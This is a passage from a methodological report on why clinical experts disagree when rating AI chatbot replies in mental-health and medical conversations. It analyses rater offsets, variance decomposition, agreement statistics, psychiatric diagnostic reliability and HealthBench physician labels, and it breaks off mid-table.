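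Hiding who wrote a reply may not be enough, because experts guess. In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, licensed psychologists and psychotherapists rated advice from both sources without being told which was which. They couldn't tell the two apart, but about 94% preferred the advice they believed an expert had written. The ratings alone can't show whether the belief led to the preference or the other way round. After each rating, an evaluator can at least ask the expert who they think wrote the reply. If two experts disagree mainly where their guesses differ, their beliefs about AI advice are a likely cause.

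Finally, every expert should rate every transcript. One can think of a rating as a sum:

rating = overall average + conversation + expert offset + case-specific disagreement + occasion noise

The conversation term is how much better or worse a conversation is than the average one, and the offset is the expert's general strictness or leniency. Case-specific disagreement is disagreement between experts about particular conversations that their general strictness or leniency doesn't explain. Occasion noise is how much one expert's ratings of the same conversation vary from one time to another.

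When every expert rates every conversation, averaging by conversation and by expert separates the first three terms from the rest. If instead one clinician rates the conversations about suicide and another rates the ones about work stress, a low average from the first could mean that the clinician is strict or that the conversations were worse.

*MATRI* (2026), a study of an AI assistant for maternal health, shows the drawback of not having every expert rate every answer. Three medical professionals rated 59 answers, but all three rated only 18 of them. Two rated another 25, and a single expert rated the other 16, which therefore provide no information about agreement. Each pair of experts had about 26 answers in common on average. Weighted kappa was 0.45 for correctness and 0.14 for communication quality, which fits the pattern of the other studies, but both estimates are uncertain because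 the experts shared so few answers. The design let the team cover more answers for the same effort, which is sensible for comparing chatbots but poorly suited to testing whether a question is well posed.

Even complete ratings don't separate the last two terms of the sum, because a single rating can't show whether the expert would give it again. Kumar and colleagues' design has this limit. To separate the terms, the evaluator can have experts rate some transcripts again a few weeks later, without pointing out the repeats. If a clinician rates the cancelled-dinner conversation 2 in March and 4 in May, a colleague's 4 in March is no evidence that their standards differ.

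### Four questions in place of "Was the user helped?"

An evaluator can use these lessons to replace the broad question with narrower ones. The table gives examples for the case of the woman who cancelled dinner with her sister.

| Narrower question | What in the text could settle it |
|---|---|
| Did the chatbot suggest a specific step the user could take? | A sentence that proposes one. Here it is the short message to the sister in the morning. |
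| Did the chatbot ask about something important that the user had left out? | A question in one of the chatbot's turns, for example about how often she cancels. Here there is none. |
| Did the chatbot accept the user's reason for what she did, or offer another way to see it? | Sentences that agree with the reason or question it. "Everybody needs a quiet night sometimes" treats staying in as normal. |
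| Did the user report feeling or acting differently afterwards? | The user's own later words. Here she says that she feels better. In the longer version she also reports having had dinner with her sister. |

The first two questions resemble ones on which Kumar and colleagues' experts agreed well, although the second needs a short list of what counts as "important". The third is close to Chi and colleagues' endorsing score and will probably need worked examples of borderline replies before experts agree on it. The fourth should be easy, but it concerns only what the user reported, and her dinner with her sister might have happened without the chatbot.

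For all four, the evaluator should ask the experts to mark the words they relied on. If two experts mark the same sentence but give different ratings, they have different standards. If they mark different sentences, they may have noticed different things, and one may change the rating after seeing what the other found.

The two clinicians from the earlier example would probably give the same answers to all four questions, but they would still disagree about whether the conversation helped. The evaluator would then know that they had read the conversation the same way and disagreed about what counts as help.

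## When disagreement follows the expert

The clinician who rated the cancelled-dinner reply as unhelpful may rate most replies as unhelpful. If so, the disagreement has more to do with that clinician than with the conversation. Detecting such a habit requires comparing both clinicians' ratings across a set of conversations.

### Finding an expert's offset

Suppose the lenient clinician rates four replies 4, 4, 5 and 5, and the strict one rates the same replies 2, 2, 3 and 3. The evaluator first compares their means, 4.5 and 2.5. A few extreme ratings can distort a mean, so it also helps to count how often each clinician gave the higher rating. The lenient clinician did so every time, whereas two clinicians with no offset would each do so about equally often. The evaluator then subtracts each clinician's mean from their own ratings. Both are left with −0.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 0.5, so their whole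 disagreement came from the offset.

The two versions of the ICC give the same comparison. The absolute-agreement version, which counts offsets as disagreement, is 0.14 for these ratings, and the consistency version is 1. If removing the offsets barely changes a low ICC, the cause may be that the experts disagree about particular conversations, that they rate inconsistently from day to day, or that the conversations are too alike.

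Evaluators should run these checks separately for each question, because an expert can be strict about warmth and lenient about danger. They should also explain any offset, because a clinician who gives lower ratings than colleagues may hold a higher standard, picture more fragile users, or distrust advice from AI, and any of these would lower the ratings in the same way.

### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

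In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) measured the offsets of three psychiatrists and then interviewed them about their ratings. The team wrote 90 messages from imagined users with problems such as depression, psychosis, addiction and ADHD, varying the clinical severity and how openly the user described the problem. In one guarded message, the user hints that an after-work routine has become more "elaborate", while in the open version the user says that the drinking has got much worse. GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4 and Llama 3.2 each answered every message, giving 360 replies.

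The psychiatrists began with a 90-minute calibration session, where they reviewed the rating scales, rated practice examples and discussed their differences. Each then rated every reply alone, without knowing which model had written it, on eight factors from 1 (worst) to 5 (best). The users were imaginary, and each exchange ended with the model's reply.

The table gives each psychiatrist's mean and two measures of agreement. The last column, calculated from the ICC, shows how many such experts would be needed for their average to reach a reliability of 0.8.

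| Factor | Mean, A | Mean, B | Mean, C | Single-rater ICC | Alpha | Experts needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boundaries and ethical disclaimers | 3.82 | 3.54 | 2.13 | 0.087 | −0.203 | 42 |
| Likelihood of potential harm | 4.33 | 3.96 | 4.78 | 0.161 | −0.014 | 21 |
| Severity of potential harm | 4.32 | 3.94 | 4.73 | 0.186 | −0.001 | 18 |
| Correctness | 4.28 | 3.78 | 3.79 | 0.204 | 0.067 | 16 |
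| Empathy and validation | 4.19 | 3.65 | 2.94 | 0.204 | −0.024 | 16 |
| Relevance | 4.42 | 3.76 | 3.69 | 0.256 | 0.062 | 12 |
| Actionability and encouragement | 4.20 | 3.73 | 3.51 | 0.274 | 0.131 | 11 |
| Active listening | 3.94 | 3.72 | 3.54 | 0.295 | 0.209 | 10 |

The ICCs range from 0.087 to 0.295, and Jafari and colleagues count anything below 0.40 as poor. When they pooled all eight factors, the ICC was 0.269, higher than for six of the individual factors. Pooling inflates agreement here, as it did in DistressBench, because all three psychiatrists gave higher scores on the harm factors than on boundaries.

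A gave higher scores overall, with a mean of 4.19 across all factors, compared with 3.76 for B and 3.64 for C. A rated higher than C in 52% of comparisons and lower in 15%, and they tied in the rest. A also rated higher than B about three times as often as lower. B and C were closer overall, with B higher in 37% of comparisons and C in 31%, but the table shows that C gave much lower scores than B for boundaries and empathy and much higher ones for the two harm factors.

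### The case for principled disagreement

In interviews of 45 to 60 minutes, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Psychiatrist A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone, and generally passed replies that did no harm even if they did little good. B cared most about whether the person would seek help, and saw a safe but cold reply as a failure. C stressed the user's culture and circumstances, which a chatbot can't see.

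Boundaries are the clearest example. C gave 332 of the 360 replies (92%) a score of 2, while A's scores were spread over 3, 4 and 5. C explained that a reply earned a high score only if it reminded the user that it came from an AI, not a professional, and was surprised that so few did. According to A, a reply set an appropriate boundary if it didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help.

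Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle, each applying a coherent clinical philosophy. The researchers consider neither A's rule nor C's clinically unreasonable, and they think better measurement would not produce agreement. They also doubt that further calibration would help, since it might only teach the psychiatrists to conform, though this would have to be tested experimentally.

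C's explanation deserves weight because it fits the scores. C gave 332 replies the same boundary score, which would normally suggest inattention, but the other 28 scores averaged about 3.6, as they might if those replies did mention being an AI. Jafari and colleagues have released the replies and ratings, so anyone can check whether the reminder appears in those 28 replies and is missing from the rest.

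### Did the rubric cause the disagreement on boundaries?

A and C may have interpreted a badly worded scale differently. A 2 on boundaries describes a reply that both lacks a disclaimer and oversteps into diagnosis or treatment plans. A 4 requires a clear statement of the chatbot's role and, where warranted, a recommendation of professional care. A reply that suggests seeing a therapist, diagnoses nothing and doesn't mention that the chatbot is an AI fits neither description. C seems to have scored such replies on the missing disclaimer, while A scored them on the absence of overstepping.

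An evaluator could split the factor into two observable questions: whether the chatbot identifies itself as an AI in the reply, and whether it offers a diagnosis or treatment plan. The psychiatrists would probably agree on the first almost every time. They would still disagree about whether a chatbot *ought* to identify itself in every reply, and Jafari and colleagues are right that this is a disagreement about values. But it concerns chatbots in general, so no transcript could settle it, and an evaluator could find out each expert's view without having anyone rate 360 replies.

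The low agreement on boundaries therefore shows that the question was ill posed as written. Nobody tried the reworded version, so rewording might still fix the problem.

### The direction of the harm scales

Another argument that the disagreement is principled depends on what a high harm score means. Jafari and colleagues say in their results that higher scores on the two harm factors indicate more potential harm. C gave the highest scores on those factors and the lowest on most of the quality factors, so they infer that C saw the replies as both more harmful and less adequate than the others did. They take this as a sign of a unified clinical framework.

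The rubric in the paper's appendix has the scales the other way round. For severity, 1 means death or irreversible harm is likely and 5 means no foreseeable harm. For likelihood, 1 means a user is nearly certain to act on harmful content and 5 means the reply contains no harmful content or discourages it. In the paper's description of the method, 5 is also the best score on every factor. If the psychiatrists followed the rubric, which the rating screen displayed beside each reply, C saw the *least* harm of the three.

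The appendix is very probably right. Average harm scores ran from 3.94 to 4.78. If high scores meant more harm, the psychiatrists would have rated the typical reply extremely dangerous and also given it nearly 4 out of 5 for correctness.

C was therefore strict about empathy and boundaries and lenient about harm. These ratings are compatible, since a reply can be harmless and still leave out something a psychiatrist thinks it should contain. But they no longer support the idea that C was demanding about everything, and C's overall mean of 3.64 describes them poorly.

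### What a negative alpha means

Alpha for boundaries was −0.203, and its confidence interval excluded zero. Jafari and colleagues describe this as disagreement worse than chance, and explain that "when one rater scored high, others systematically scored low". That could mean that the psychiatrists ranked the replies in opposite orders, or that one gave higher scores throughout.

A constant offset between raters can push alpha below zero by itself. The two clinicians who rated four replies 4, 4, 5, 5 and 2, 2, 3, 3 ranked them identically, but their ratings of each reply differ by 2, so the average squared distance within a reply is 4. Two ratings drawn at random from all eight have an average squared distance of 2.86, because a random draw often pairs two ratings by the same clinician. Alpha is therefore 1 − 4/2.86, or −0.40.

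The published counts for boundaries show that C's score hardly depended on A's, so the two did not rank the replies in opposite orders. C gave a 2 in 163 of the 170 cases (96%) where A gave a 4, and in 169 of the 190 cases (89%) where A gave a 3 or a 5.

It is also possible to estimate how well the psychiatrists would have agreed on boundaries without their offsets. The variance between their three means is about 0.82. Given those means and the published counts, the variance within each psychiatrist's own scores must average at least 0.32. Taking the variance between experts out of the ICC's denominator raises it from 0.087 to at most

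0.087 × (0.82 + 0.32) / 0.32 = 0.31

The offsets thus account for most of the disagreement on boundaries, but agreement would still be poor without them. For correctness, where B and C had nearly identical means, the same kind of calculation puts agreement without offsets at 0.30 at most, which is also poor.

Each psychiatrist rated each reply only once, so nobody can tell how much of the remaining disagreement is occasion noise. Such noise can hardly explain C's long run of 2s, but it could explain a one-point difference on a single reply.

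### What three interviews can establish

After the psychiatrists had given their ratings, interviewers asked them why the ratings differed. People asked to explain a pattern can usually find a reason, but it may not be the one that guided them at the time. Jafari and colleagues recommend that future raters declare their clinical framework before they start. An evaluator could then run a better test by using each declaration to predict that expert's offsets and checking the prediction.

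Some of the psychiatrists' comments suggest that they disagreed because they lacked information, not because they held different principles. B said that raters have to picture the person receiving the reply, and "I might imagine a different person than you do." A rater who habitually pictures an isolated user with no doctor will give ratings that are lower by a steady amount than those of a rater who pictures a user with a therapist and a supportive family, even if the two share every standard. A few lines about who the user is might remove that difference. Jafari and colleagues also acknowledge that raters' prior views about using AI for mental health support probably shaped their scores.

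The panel had only one psychiatrist for each outlook. A had four years of clinical experience, B had thirteen and C had eight. They also differed in specialty and in the kinds of therapy they practised, and any of these differences might explain an offset. All three trained in the United States. Jafari and colleagues present their result as an existence proof and ask for replication with other panels. That seems right, since physician identity played only a small role in HealthBench, OpenAI's physician-graded test of health conversations.

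### Suicide, self-harm and ADHD

The psychiatrists disagreed more about some kinds of message than others. Jafari and colleagues measured disagreement as the average distance of the three ratings from their mean. Ratings of 4, 4 and 3 give a distance of 0.44, and ratings of 3, 4 and 5 give 0.67. This distance averaged 0.598 for messages about suicidal thoughts, 0.566 for self-harm and 0.461 for ADHD. It was slightly higher for messages about hallucinations, at 0.602, although they name suicide and self-harm in their abstract as the categories with the most disagreement.

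The difference between suicide and ADHD was 0.137, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.024 to 0.256. It is probably real, but it is small next to the offsets, and the two categories are near opposite ends of a list of ten. Unless Jafari and colleagues chose the pair in advance, the interval makes the difference look more certain than it is. They suggest that psychiatrists differ in how much risk they tolerate and in how directive they think a chatbot should be with someone in danger.

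Offsets can also create an apparent difference between topics. C gave nearly every reply a 2 on boundaries, so the distance on that factor depended mostly on A's and B's scores. It was 0.44 if both gave a 3 and 0.89 if both gave a 4. Replies to suicidal users may have recommended professional help more often than replies about ADHD. A and B would then have scored them higher, which would have increased the measured disagreement even if no expert found suicide harder to judge. The same effect may explain why disagreement on boundaries was greatest for GPT-5's replies (0.92, against 0.76 for Grok-4's). Evaluators should therefore check the offsets on each question before concluding that experts disagree more about a certain kind of conversation.

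### Adding experts until the average is stable

The Spearman-Brown formula gives a reliability of 0.525 for the average of three experts if a single expert's reliability is 0.269, and Jafari and colleagues report that same value. Solving the formula for the number of experts gives

k = target × (1 − R) / (R × (1 − target))

where R is the reliability of one expert. For a target of 0.8 and the pooled value of 0.269, k is 10.9, so the panel needs 11 experts. For boundaries, with an R of 0.087, it needs 42.

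These numbers are rough. The confidence interval for boundaries runs from 0.051 to 0.123, which corresponds to between 75 and 29 experts. The uncertainty is probably even greater than that, because such a narrow interval must come mainly from the number of replies, and the panel had only three psychiatrists.

Suppose an evaluator did recruit 42 psychiatrists, and half followed C's rule and half followed A's. A reply that recommends a therapist but never mentions being an AI would get a 2 from one half and a 4 from the other, for an average of 3. Another 42 psychiatrists from the same population would produce much the same average. But the rubric defines a 3 as a reply with a partial disclaimer that is still somewhat over-directive. This reply has no disclaimer and isn't over-directive, so none of the 42 would agree with that description. Jafari and colleagues object to averaging for this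 reason, and a model grader trained on such averages would have the same problem.

The average would also depend on whom the evaluator recruited. Forty-two psychiatrists who all required a disclaimer would give an average near 2, and that average would be even more stable. A large panel can show what its members think on average, but the evaluator still has to decide whether to expect a chatbot to identify itself.

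Constant offsets between experts don't affect the ranking of replies as long as every expert rates every reply, so the consistency ICC is the right value for R. On boundaries it is at most 0.31, so an evaluator would need at least nine psychiatrists for a reliable ranking, which is still a lot but far fewer than 42.

### American and British psychiatrists and the same videotapes

Kendell and colleagues (1971), in *The Diagnostic Criteria of American and British Psychiatrists*, compared two schools of psychiatrists. They filmed diagnostic interviews with eight patients, three American and five English, and showed the tapes to large audiences of trained psychiatrists in the eastern United States and the British Isles. The psychiatrists were diagnosing patients rather than judging whether anyone had been helped, but the same reasoning applies. Both audiences saw the same interviews, so neither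 had facts that the other lacked.

The two countries' diagnoses differed greatly for some patients. Kendell and colleagues concluded that American psychiatrists had a much broader concept of schizophrenia, which included part of what the British regarded as depressive illness and substantial parts of manic illness, neurotic illness and personality disorder.

A panel from one country would have missed the disagreement between countries. Suppose, to take invented figures, that 90% of the Americans and only 10% of the British diagnose a patient with schizophrenia. Two Americans picked at random will then agree 82% of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1), and so will two Britons. An American and a Briton will agree only 18% of the time (0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 0.9). An evaluator who recruited only in New York would see 82% agreement and might reasonably conclude that the tape was enough to settle the diagnosis,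 but one who recruited only in London would see the same level of agreement on the opposite answer.

The members of each panel would agree largely because of what they had learned before they saw the tape. They shared a standard for which symptoms count as schizophrenia. They probably also shared an expectation of how common it was, since a psychiatrist whose colleagues often diagnose schizophrenia will expect to see it often and will lean towards that diagnosis in doubtful cases. We can't tell from the tapes how much each contributed to their agreement.

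Boundaries other than nationality also matter. Copeland, Cooper and colleagues (1971), in *Differences in Usage of Diagnostic Labels amongst Psychiatrists in the British Isles*, used three taped interviews to compare psychiatrists who had trained at different centres in the British Isles. A panel judging benefit could likewise be divided by where its members trained or which therapy they practise. If experts agree much more often within groups than between them, high agreement within a group is weak evidence that the question is well posed.

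### What explicit criteria changed

Psychiatrists had known for some time that their diagnoses were unreliable. According to *The Development of the Feighner Criteria*, a history of an early set of diagnostic rules, studies from 1949 onward found that two psychiatrists agreed on a diagnosis hardly more often than they would have by chance. The American Psychiatric Association's *Diagnostic and Statistical Manual of Mental Disorders* (DSM) was little help. Robert Spitzer, who led work on the third edition, recalled that the second contained only general and often vague descriptions.

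In the 1970s a group at Washington University in St. Louis wrote specific criteria, named after lead author J. P. Feighner, for diagnosing 15 disorders. *Clinical criteria for psychiatric diagnosis and DSM-III* (1975) then identified differences in the rules for including and excluding patients as the largest source of unreliable diagnosis. In this report's terms, psychiatrists lacked a shared standard. DSM-III (1980) gave them one by listing symptoms for each disorder and stating how many a patient must have to be diagnosed.

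Boberg, Henriksen and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability of psychiatric diagnoses in the 21st century*, compare diagnostic agreement, measured by kappa, across several periods. For schizophrenia, kappa rose from 0.57 in a review of the older studies to 0.81 in the DSM-III field trials, then fell to 0.46 in the DSM-5 trials. For anxiety disorders, the figures were 0.45, 0.72 and 0.20.

The labels for these figures became more generous over the same period. In the 1970s researchers called a kappa satisfactory only above 0.7, while the DSM-5 team called 0.40 to 0.59 "good". Boberg and colleagues point out that this made it easier to assume that explicit criteria had solved the problem.

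The fall in kappa may exaggerate the decline. In the DSM-5 trials, two clinicians interviewed each patient separately, and a patient may tell two clinicians different things. In their own study, Boberg and colleagues avoided this problem by giving doctors written cases. In 19 countries, 1,038 doctors working in adult psychiatry read up to two of nine cases and chose a diagnosis from a fixed list. Alpha was 0.48, meaning two doctors gave the same diagnosis about 55% of the time, compared with 13% by chance. Experience made no significant difference, and fully trained psychiatrists (0.50) agreed with each other only slightly more than psychiatrists in training (0.45).

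Those doctors all had the same explicit criteria and the same information, and they still disagreed nearly half the time. A rule about how many symptoms to count leaves each doctor to decide whether what a patient says counts as a symptom. Similarly, a written definition of "helped" would probably get a panel of clinicians to answer the same question, but they would still have to decide whether a line such as "I feel better" meets the definition.

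Since each doctor read no more than two cases, the study can't show whether individual doctors lean toward a particular diagnosis, such as schizophrenia. It does show large differences between cases. For the patient with bipolar disorder, 94% of the doctors chose the diagnosis that the researchers had settled on in advance, compared with 37% to 54% for the three patients with schizophrenia.

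## When disagreement follows the conversation

An offset can't explain a disagreement that is large on one conversation and small on the next. Suppose the lenient and strict clinicians rate four conversations, and the fourth is the one about the cancelled dinner.

| | First | Second | Third | Cancelled dinner | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient clinician | 4 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| Strict clinician | 3 | 2 | 4 | 1 | 2.5 |

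The strict clinician rates conversations 1.5 points lower on average. On the cancelled dinner the gap is 3 points, so the offset explains only half of it. The rest is case-specific disagreement, unless the strict clinician happened to rate more harshly that day. If most of the disagreement in a large set of ratings is case-specific, recalibrating the experts won't help much, and the evaluator needs to find out what the contested conversations have in common.

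### Splitting ratings into their parts

Variance decomposition shows how much each part contributes. The mean of the eight ratings above is 3.25, and their squared distances from it add up to 11.5. The evaluator divides that total in three steps:

1. Replace each rating with the mean for its conversation (3.5, 2.5, 4.5 or 2.5). The squared distances from 3.25 now add up to 5.5, which is the part due to differences between conversations.
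2. Replace each rating with the mean for its clinician (4 or 2.5). The squared distances add up to 4.5, the part due to offsets.
3. Subtract both from the total. The remainder is 1.5, and three quarters of it comes from the cancelled dinner.

The shares are 48% for conversations, 39% for offsets and 13% for the remainder, which mixes case-specific disagreement with occasion noise. Larger studies use the same logic but fit a statistical model that also accounts for the small number of ratings behind each mean.

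If the evaluator skips the first step, the remainder grows from 1.5 to 7, or 61% of the total. Most of that would come from the two clinicians' agreement that the third conversation went better than the second, not from any disagreement between them.

When experts answer several questions about each conversation, the variation in their scores has more parts. *Development of peer assessment rubrics in simulation-based learning*, a study of medical students' resuscitation skills, lists seven for a design in which every rater scores every person on every item. For support conversations, the seven would be the conversation, the question, the expert, the three pairings of these, and a remainder. The expert-question part is large when a clinician is strict about warmth but lenient about danger. The expert-conversation part is large when two clinicians disagree about one user across all the questions.

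Whether an evaluator can separate the parts depends on who rated what. The table covers a single question.

| Design | What the evaluator can separate | What stays mixed |
|---|---|---|
| One expert per conversation, one rating | Nothing | Differences between conversations and all disagreement |
| A different set of experts for each conversation | Conversations from disagreement | Offsets, case-specific disagreement and occasion noise |
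| Every expert rates every conversation once | Conversations and offsets | Case-specific disagreement and occasion noise |
| Every expert rates every conversation twice | All four parts | None of the four |

Kreiter, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Examining rater and occasion influences in observational assessments*, applied a version of the second design to medical students instead of conversations. They analyzed 299 students in emergency medicine, each rated by three supervising doctors on two occasions. Differences between students made up 23% of the variance, and differences between the doctors rating the same student made up 59%. The remaining 18% came from occasions and all other sources.

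Because the model treated each student as having a separate set of doctors, the 59% includes both differences in the doctors' strictness and disagreement about particular students. Kreiter and colleagues find the disagreement more worrying than the strictness, which only means that some doctors expect more. Doctors who rank the same students differently may be assessing different things, or may disagree about what the rating should reflect. The same worry would apply to a panel rating support conversations, since experts who assess different things don't share a standard.

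### HealthBench's physician labels

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, preprint, February 2026) reanalyzes 60,896 judgments by 186 physicians from HealthBench, OpenAI's test of health conversations. For each judgment, a physician read a conversation and an AI response and marked whether the response met a written criterion. The criteria belong to seven clusters, including emergency referrals, seeking context, and hedging (how a response expresses uncertainty). Judging whether a response meets a criterion differs from judging whether it helps the user, but both require an expert to decide whether the response was good enough.

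Each of the 29,511 cases in this dataset consists of one conversation, one response and one of 34 criteria. Most cases (94.1%) had exactly two physician judges, and none had more than five. Physicians marked the criterion as met in 77.0% of judgments and disagreed with each other in 22.5% of cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas then divided the variance in the met-or-not-met labels:

| Part | Share of variance |
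|---|---|
| Physician | 2.4% |
| Criterion | 15.8% |
| Residual | 81.8% |

The physician's share is small, unlike the large offsets among the three psychiatrists. Borgohain and Mariathas also removed the votes of seven physicians whose grading was unusually inconsistent, but overall disagreement fell by only 0.06 percentage points. They conclude that disagreement in HealthBench is overwhelmingly case-specific.

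That conclusion depends on what the residual contains. Borgohain and Mariathas describe it as "pattern noise plus occasion noise", borrowing terms from *Noise* (2021), a book on inconsistent judgment by Daniel Kahneman and two co-authors. *Noise is an underrecognized problem in medical decision making*, a review by Dlugos, Mazwi and colleagues (2025), defines pattern noise as an interaction between the judge and the case. On this reading, the whole 81.8% would be disagreement between physicians or inconsistency within individual physicians.

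### What the 81.8% contains

The residual can't all be disagreement, because the statistical model has terms for the physician and the criterion but none for the case. Suppose two physicians agree that one response to a question about chest pain plainly meets a criterion about emergency care and that another plainly fails it. The difference between the two responses still goes into the residual, just as the differences between conversations did when the evaluator skipped the first step above.

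*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) describes the same problem with a common measure of pattern noise. In its hypothetical example, people label 100 sentences as plausible or implausible. Everyone agrees that 60 are plausible and 40 are not, so there is no noise, but the measure is 0.49 because it counts real differences between the sentences.

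Two of HealthBench's overall figures are enough to estimate how much of the variance is disagreement. The following arithmetic is not from the preprint, and it treats every case as having two physicians:

1. Two physicians who each marked 77% of criteria as met at random would disagree in 2 × 0.77 × 0.23 = 35.4% of cases.
2. They actually disagreed in 22.5%, so kappa is 1 − 0.225 / 0.354 = 0.36.
3. With met scored as 1 and not met as 0, the labels have a total variance of 0.77 × 0.23 = 0.177.
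4. The variance within cases is half the average squared difference between two labels for the same case. That difference is 1 when the physicians disagree and 0 when they agree, so the variance within cases is 0.225 / 2 = 0.1125.
5. Disagreement therefore makes up 0.1125 / 0.177, or about 64%, of the variance. The other 36% comes from differences between cases on which physicians agree.

Kappa and the 36% are the same number. This version of kappa assumes that both raters use the same overall rate, and Vanbelle, Hernandez Engelhart and Blix (2024) call it the intraclass kappa in *A comprehensive guide to study the agreement and reliability*. Given the approximations, the safest estimate is that roughly 60% of the variance is disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas also report that 22.0% of physician pairs disagreed, and using that figure gives 62%.

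In the preprint, Borgohain and Mariathas added a term for each pairing of physician and criterion, which halved the criterion's share and left the residual unchanged. About 8 of the 15.8 points therefore seem to come from physicians being strict on some criteria and lenient on others, which is also a form of disagreement. The next table shows the estimated shares with and without this term.

| Part of the variance | Without the adjustment | With the adjustment |
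|---|---|---|
| Physicians' overall strictness | 2% | 2% |
| Physicians' strictness on particular criteria | not separated | 8% |
| Case-specific disagreement and occasion noise | 61% | 53% |
| How often each criterion is met | 16% | 8% |
| Differences between responses on which physicians agree | 21% | 29% |

The last row is part of the residual, so between a quarter and just over a third of the 81.8% is not disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas are right that case-specific disagreement and occasion noise are still the largest part. But they treat physicians' disagreement as a limit on how well GPT-4.1 can score as a grader, and anyone who takes 81.8% as the size of that disagreement will set the limit too low.

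In the adjusted column, physicians also account for about a tenth of the variance, rather than 2.4%, when differences in their strictness on particular criteria are included. Psychiatrist C's overall mean hid similar differences between questions.

The kappa of 0.36 also overstates agreement, because pooling all 34 criteria inflates it, as pooling did in DistressBench. A typical kappa within a criterion is about 0.25 to 0.31, which is only "fair" on the Landis and Koch scale. The ten physicians in *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions* reached 0.612, but they judged whether answers were correct, which for many clinical questions can be checked in a textbook.

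The prevalence paradox, by contrast, lowers kappa, since most of the labels were "met". If HealthBench's physicians had agreed just as often on responses that met half the criteria, their kappa would have been 0.55.

Leaving out the case term also leads the preprint to compare two numbers that measure different things. Borgohain and Mariathas note that a study in which clinicians rated AI responses on a graded scale found an ICC of 0.43, much higher than their own 2.4%, and suggest that yes-or-no labels may hide some of the structure in physicians' judgments. But the 0.43 measures how well clinicians agreed, while the 2.4% measures how much physicians varied in overall strictness. The 0.43 should instead be compared with the kappa of 0.36, which is not far from it.

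### Features that did not predict disagreement

If disagreement follows the case, some feature of the case ought to predict it. Borgohain and Mariathas tried several, with little success.

Borgohain and Mariathas first used an AI model to sort the conversations by medical specialty. Physicians disagreed on 20.8% of cases in family medicine and 24.1% in emergency medicine. Vascular surgery had the highest rate, 31.8%, but only 44 cases. An overall test found some variation between specialties, but none of the 300 comparisons between two specialties was significant after correction for the number of comparisons. Physicians also agreed no better within their own specialty, but that test was weak because Borgohain and Mariathas had to guess physicians' specialties from the kinds of cases they had judged.

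HealthBench's own labels for theme, category and type of criterion changed the residual by just 0.12%. That test measured whether the labels explain which criteria are met, so it doesn't rule out that they mark cases on which physicians often disagree. Disagreement did vary between HealthBench's clusters, from 19.2% for hedging to 30.0% for seeking context.

The wording of the criteria had a small effect on how much physicians disagreed. Three AI models classified each criterion as factual, procedural or normative (calling for a value judgment). Physicians disagreed more on the normative criteria, as one would expect if observable questions are easier to agree on. But wording and the lengths of the criterion and response together explained only about 1.2% of the variation in disagreement. The models often classified the same criterion differently, which may have hidden a larger effect.

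Borgohain and Mariathas then tried to predict disagreement from the text. They measured success with the AUC, the probability that a prediction ranks a randomly chosen disputed case above a randomly chosen undisputed one. Random guessing scores 0.5 and perfect prediction scores 1. Predictions based on the number of physicians and simple features such as word counts and response length scored 0.58. Those based on embeddings, which represent the meaning of a text as a long list of numbers, scored 0.485. Other researchers did better on a more standardized task, predicting with an AUC of 0.78 when experts would disagree about diabetic eye disease in retinal images.

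These failures don't show that the disagreement is random. Borgohain and Mariathas suspect that it arises from how a particular response fits a particular criterion, which can't be seen from either text alone. It could also depend on something the user left out, which an embedding of the user's words can't represent.

With only two physicians per case, even a good prediction would often look wrong. If 90% of all physicians would mark a criterion as met, two picked at random will disagree 18% of the time. If physicians are evenly divided, two picked at random will agree half the time.

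### Why disagreement peaks on borderline responses

Borgohain and Mariathas found that the quality of the response predicted disagreement better, with an AUC of 0.689. They measured quality by the share of "met" labels, and the curve they fitted to the disagreement rate was an inverted U. Physicians disagreed in 1.9% of cases where the share was above 94%, and in 38.5% of cases where it was below half.

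Experts who broadly share a standard will still disagree about cases near its boundary. Two physicians might agree on how thorough each response's warning is, but one might require slightly more before marking the criterion as met. They would agree about a response with no warning and about one with a detailed warning, but disagree about one with half a sentence. Because the format allows only yes or no, a small difference in their thresholds is recorded as complete disagreement.

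*A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gives a clear example from the grading of Thai bar-exam essays. The examiners agreed on which legal citation a candidate had failed to name but disagreed on the grade band, because the grading rules didn't specify one for that omission. One examiner took the strict view on all three contested answers, and the other two took the generous view on all three. In a decomposition of the whole exam, much of this would look like case-specific disagreement, since the strict examiner was strict only where the rules had a gap. But the disagreement is predictable once someone identifies the gap, and adding a sentence to the rules might remove it.

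To look for the same pattern in support conversations, an evaluator can group the contested cases by type. If the same clinicians always mark down replies that reassure the user without asking a question, the panel lacks a shared rule about such replies. If clinicians switch sides from case to case, a new rule is less likely to help.

But part of the inverted U is mechanical, because the same labels determine both quality and disagreement. When two physicians disagree, they add one "met" label and one "not met" label. A set of cases with 94% of its labels marked "met" can therefore contain at most 12% disputed cases, and a set with 100% can contain none. The curve would fall towards zero at both ends even if physicians found excellent and terrible responses as hard to judge as any others.

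To reduce this effect, Borgohain and Mariathas recalculated quality for each case without using that case's own labels. The share of variation in disagreement that quality explained fell from 8.3% to 3.0%, so nearly two thirds of the apparent effect was mechanical. They acknowledge that some of the rest may also be mechanical, since cases from the same conversation still share responses.

The evidence is also stronger for good responses than for bad ones. According to the preprint, physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad outputs, but the higher of the two disagreement rates quoted above is for the lowest-quality group. When fewer than half the labels are "met", random labelling would produce at most 50% disagreement, so a rate of 38.5% means a kappa below 0.23. Perhaps few responses were obviously bad.

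### Missing information and medical uncertainty

The most direct evidence on well-posedness comes from a subset of HealthBench with 711 conversations and 8,526 cases. In a separate process, a group of physicians had agreed on what kind of uncertainty, if any, each user's message involved. Uncertainty was "reducible" if context was missing or the phrasing was ambiguous, and "irreducible" if the medicine itself was unsettled. Borgohain and Mariathas compared how often physicians disagreed about the responses in each category.

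| Uncertainty in the user's message | Cases | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
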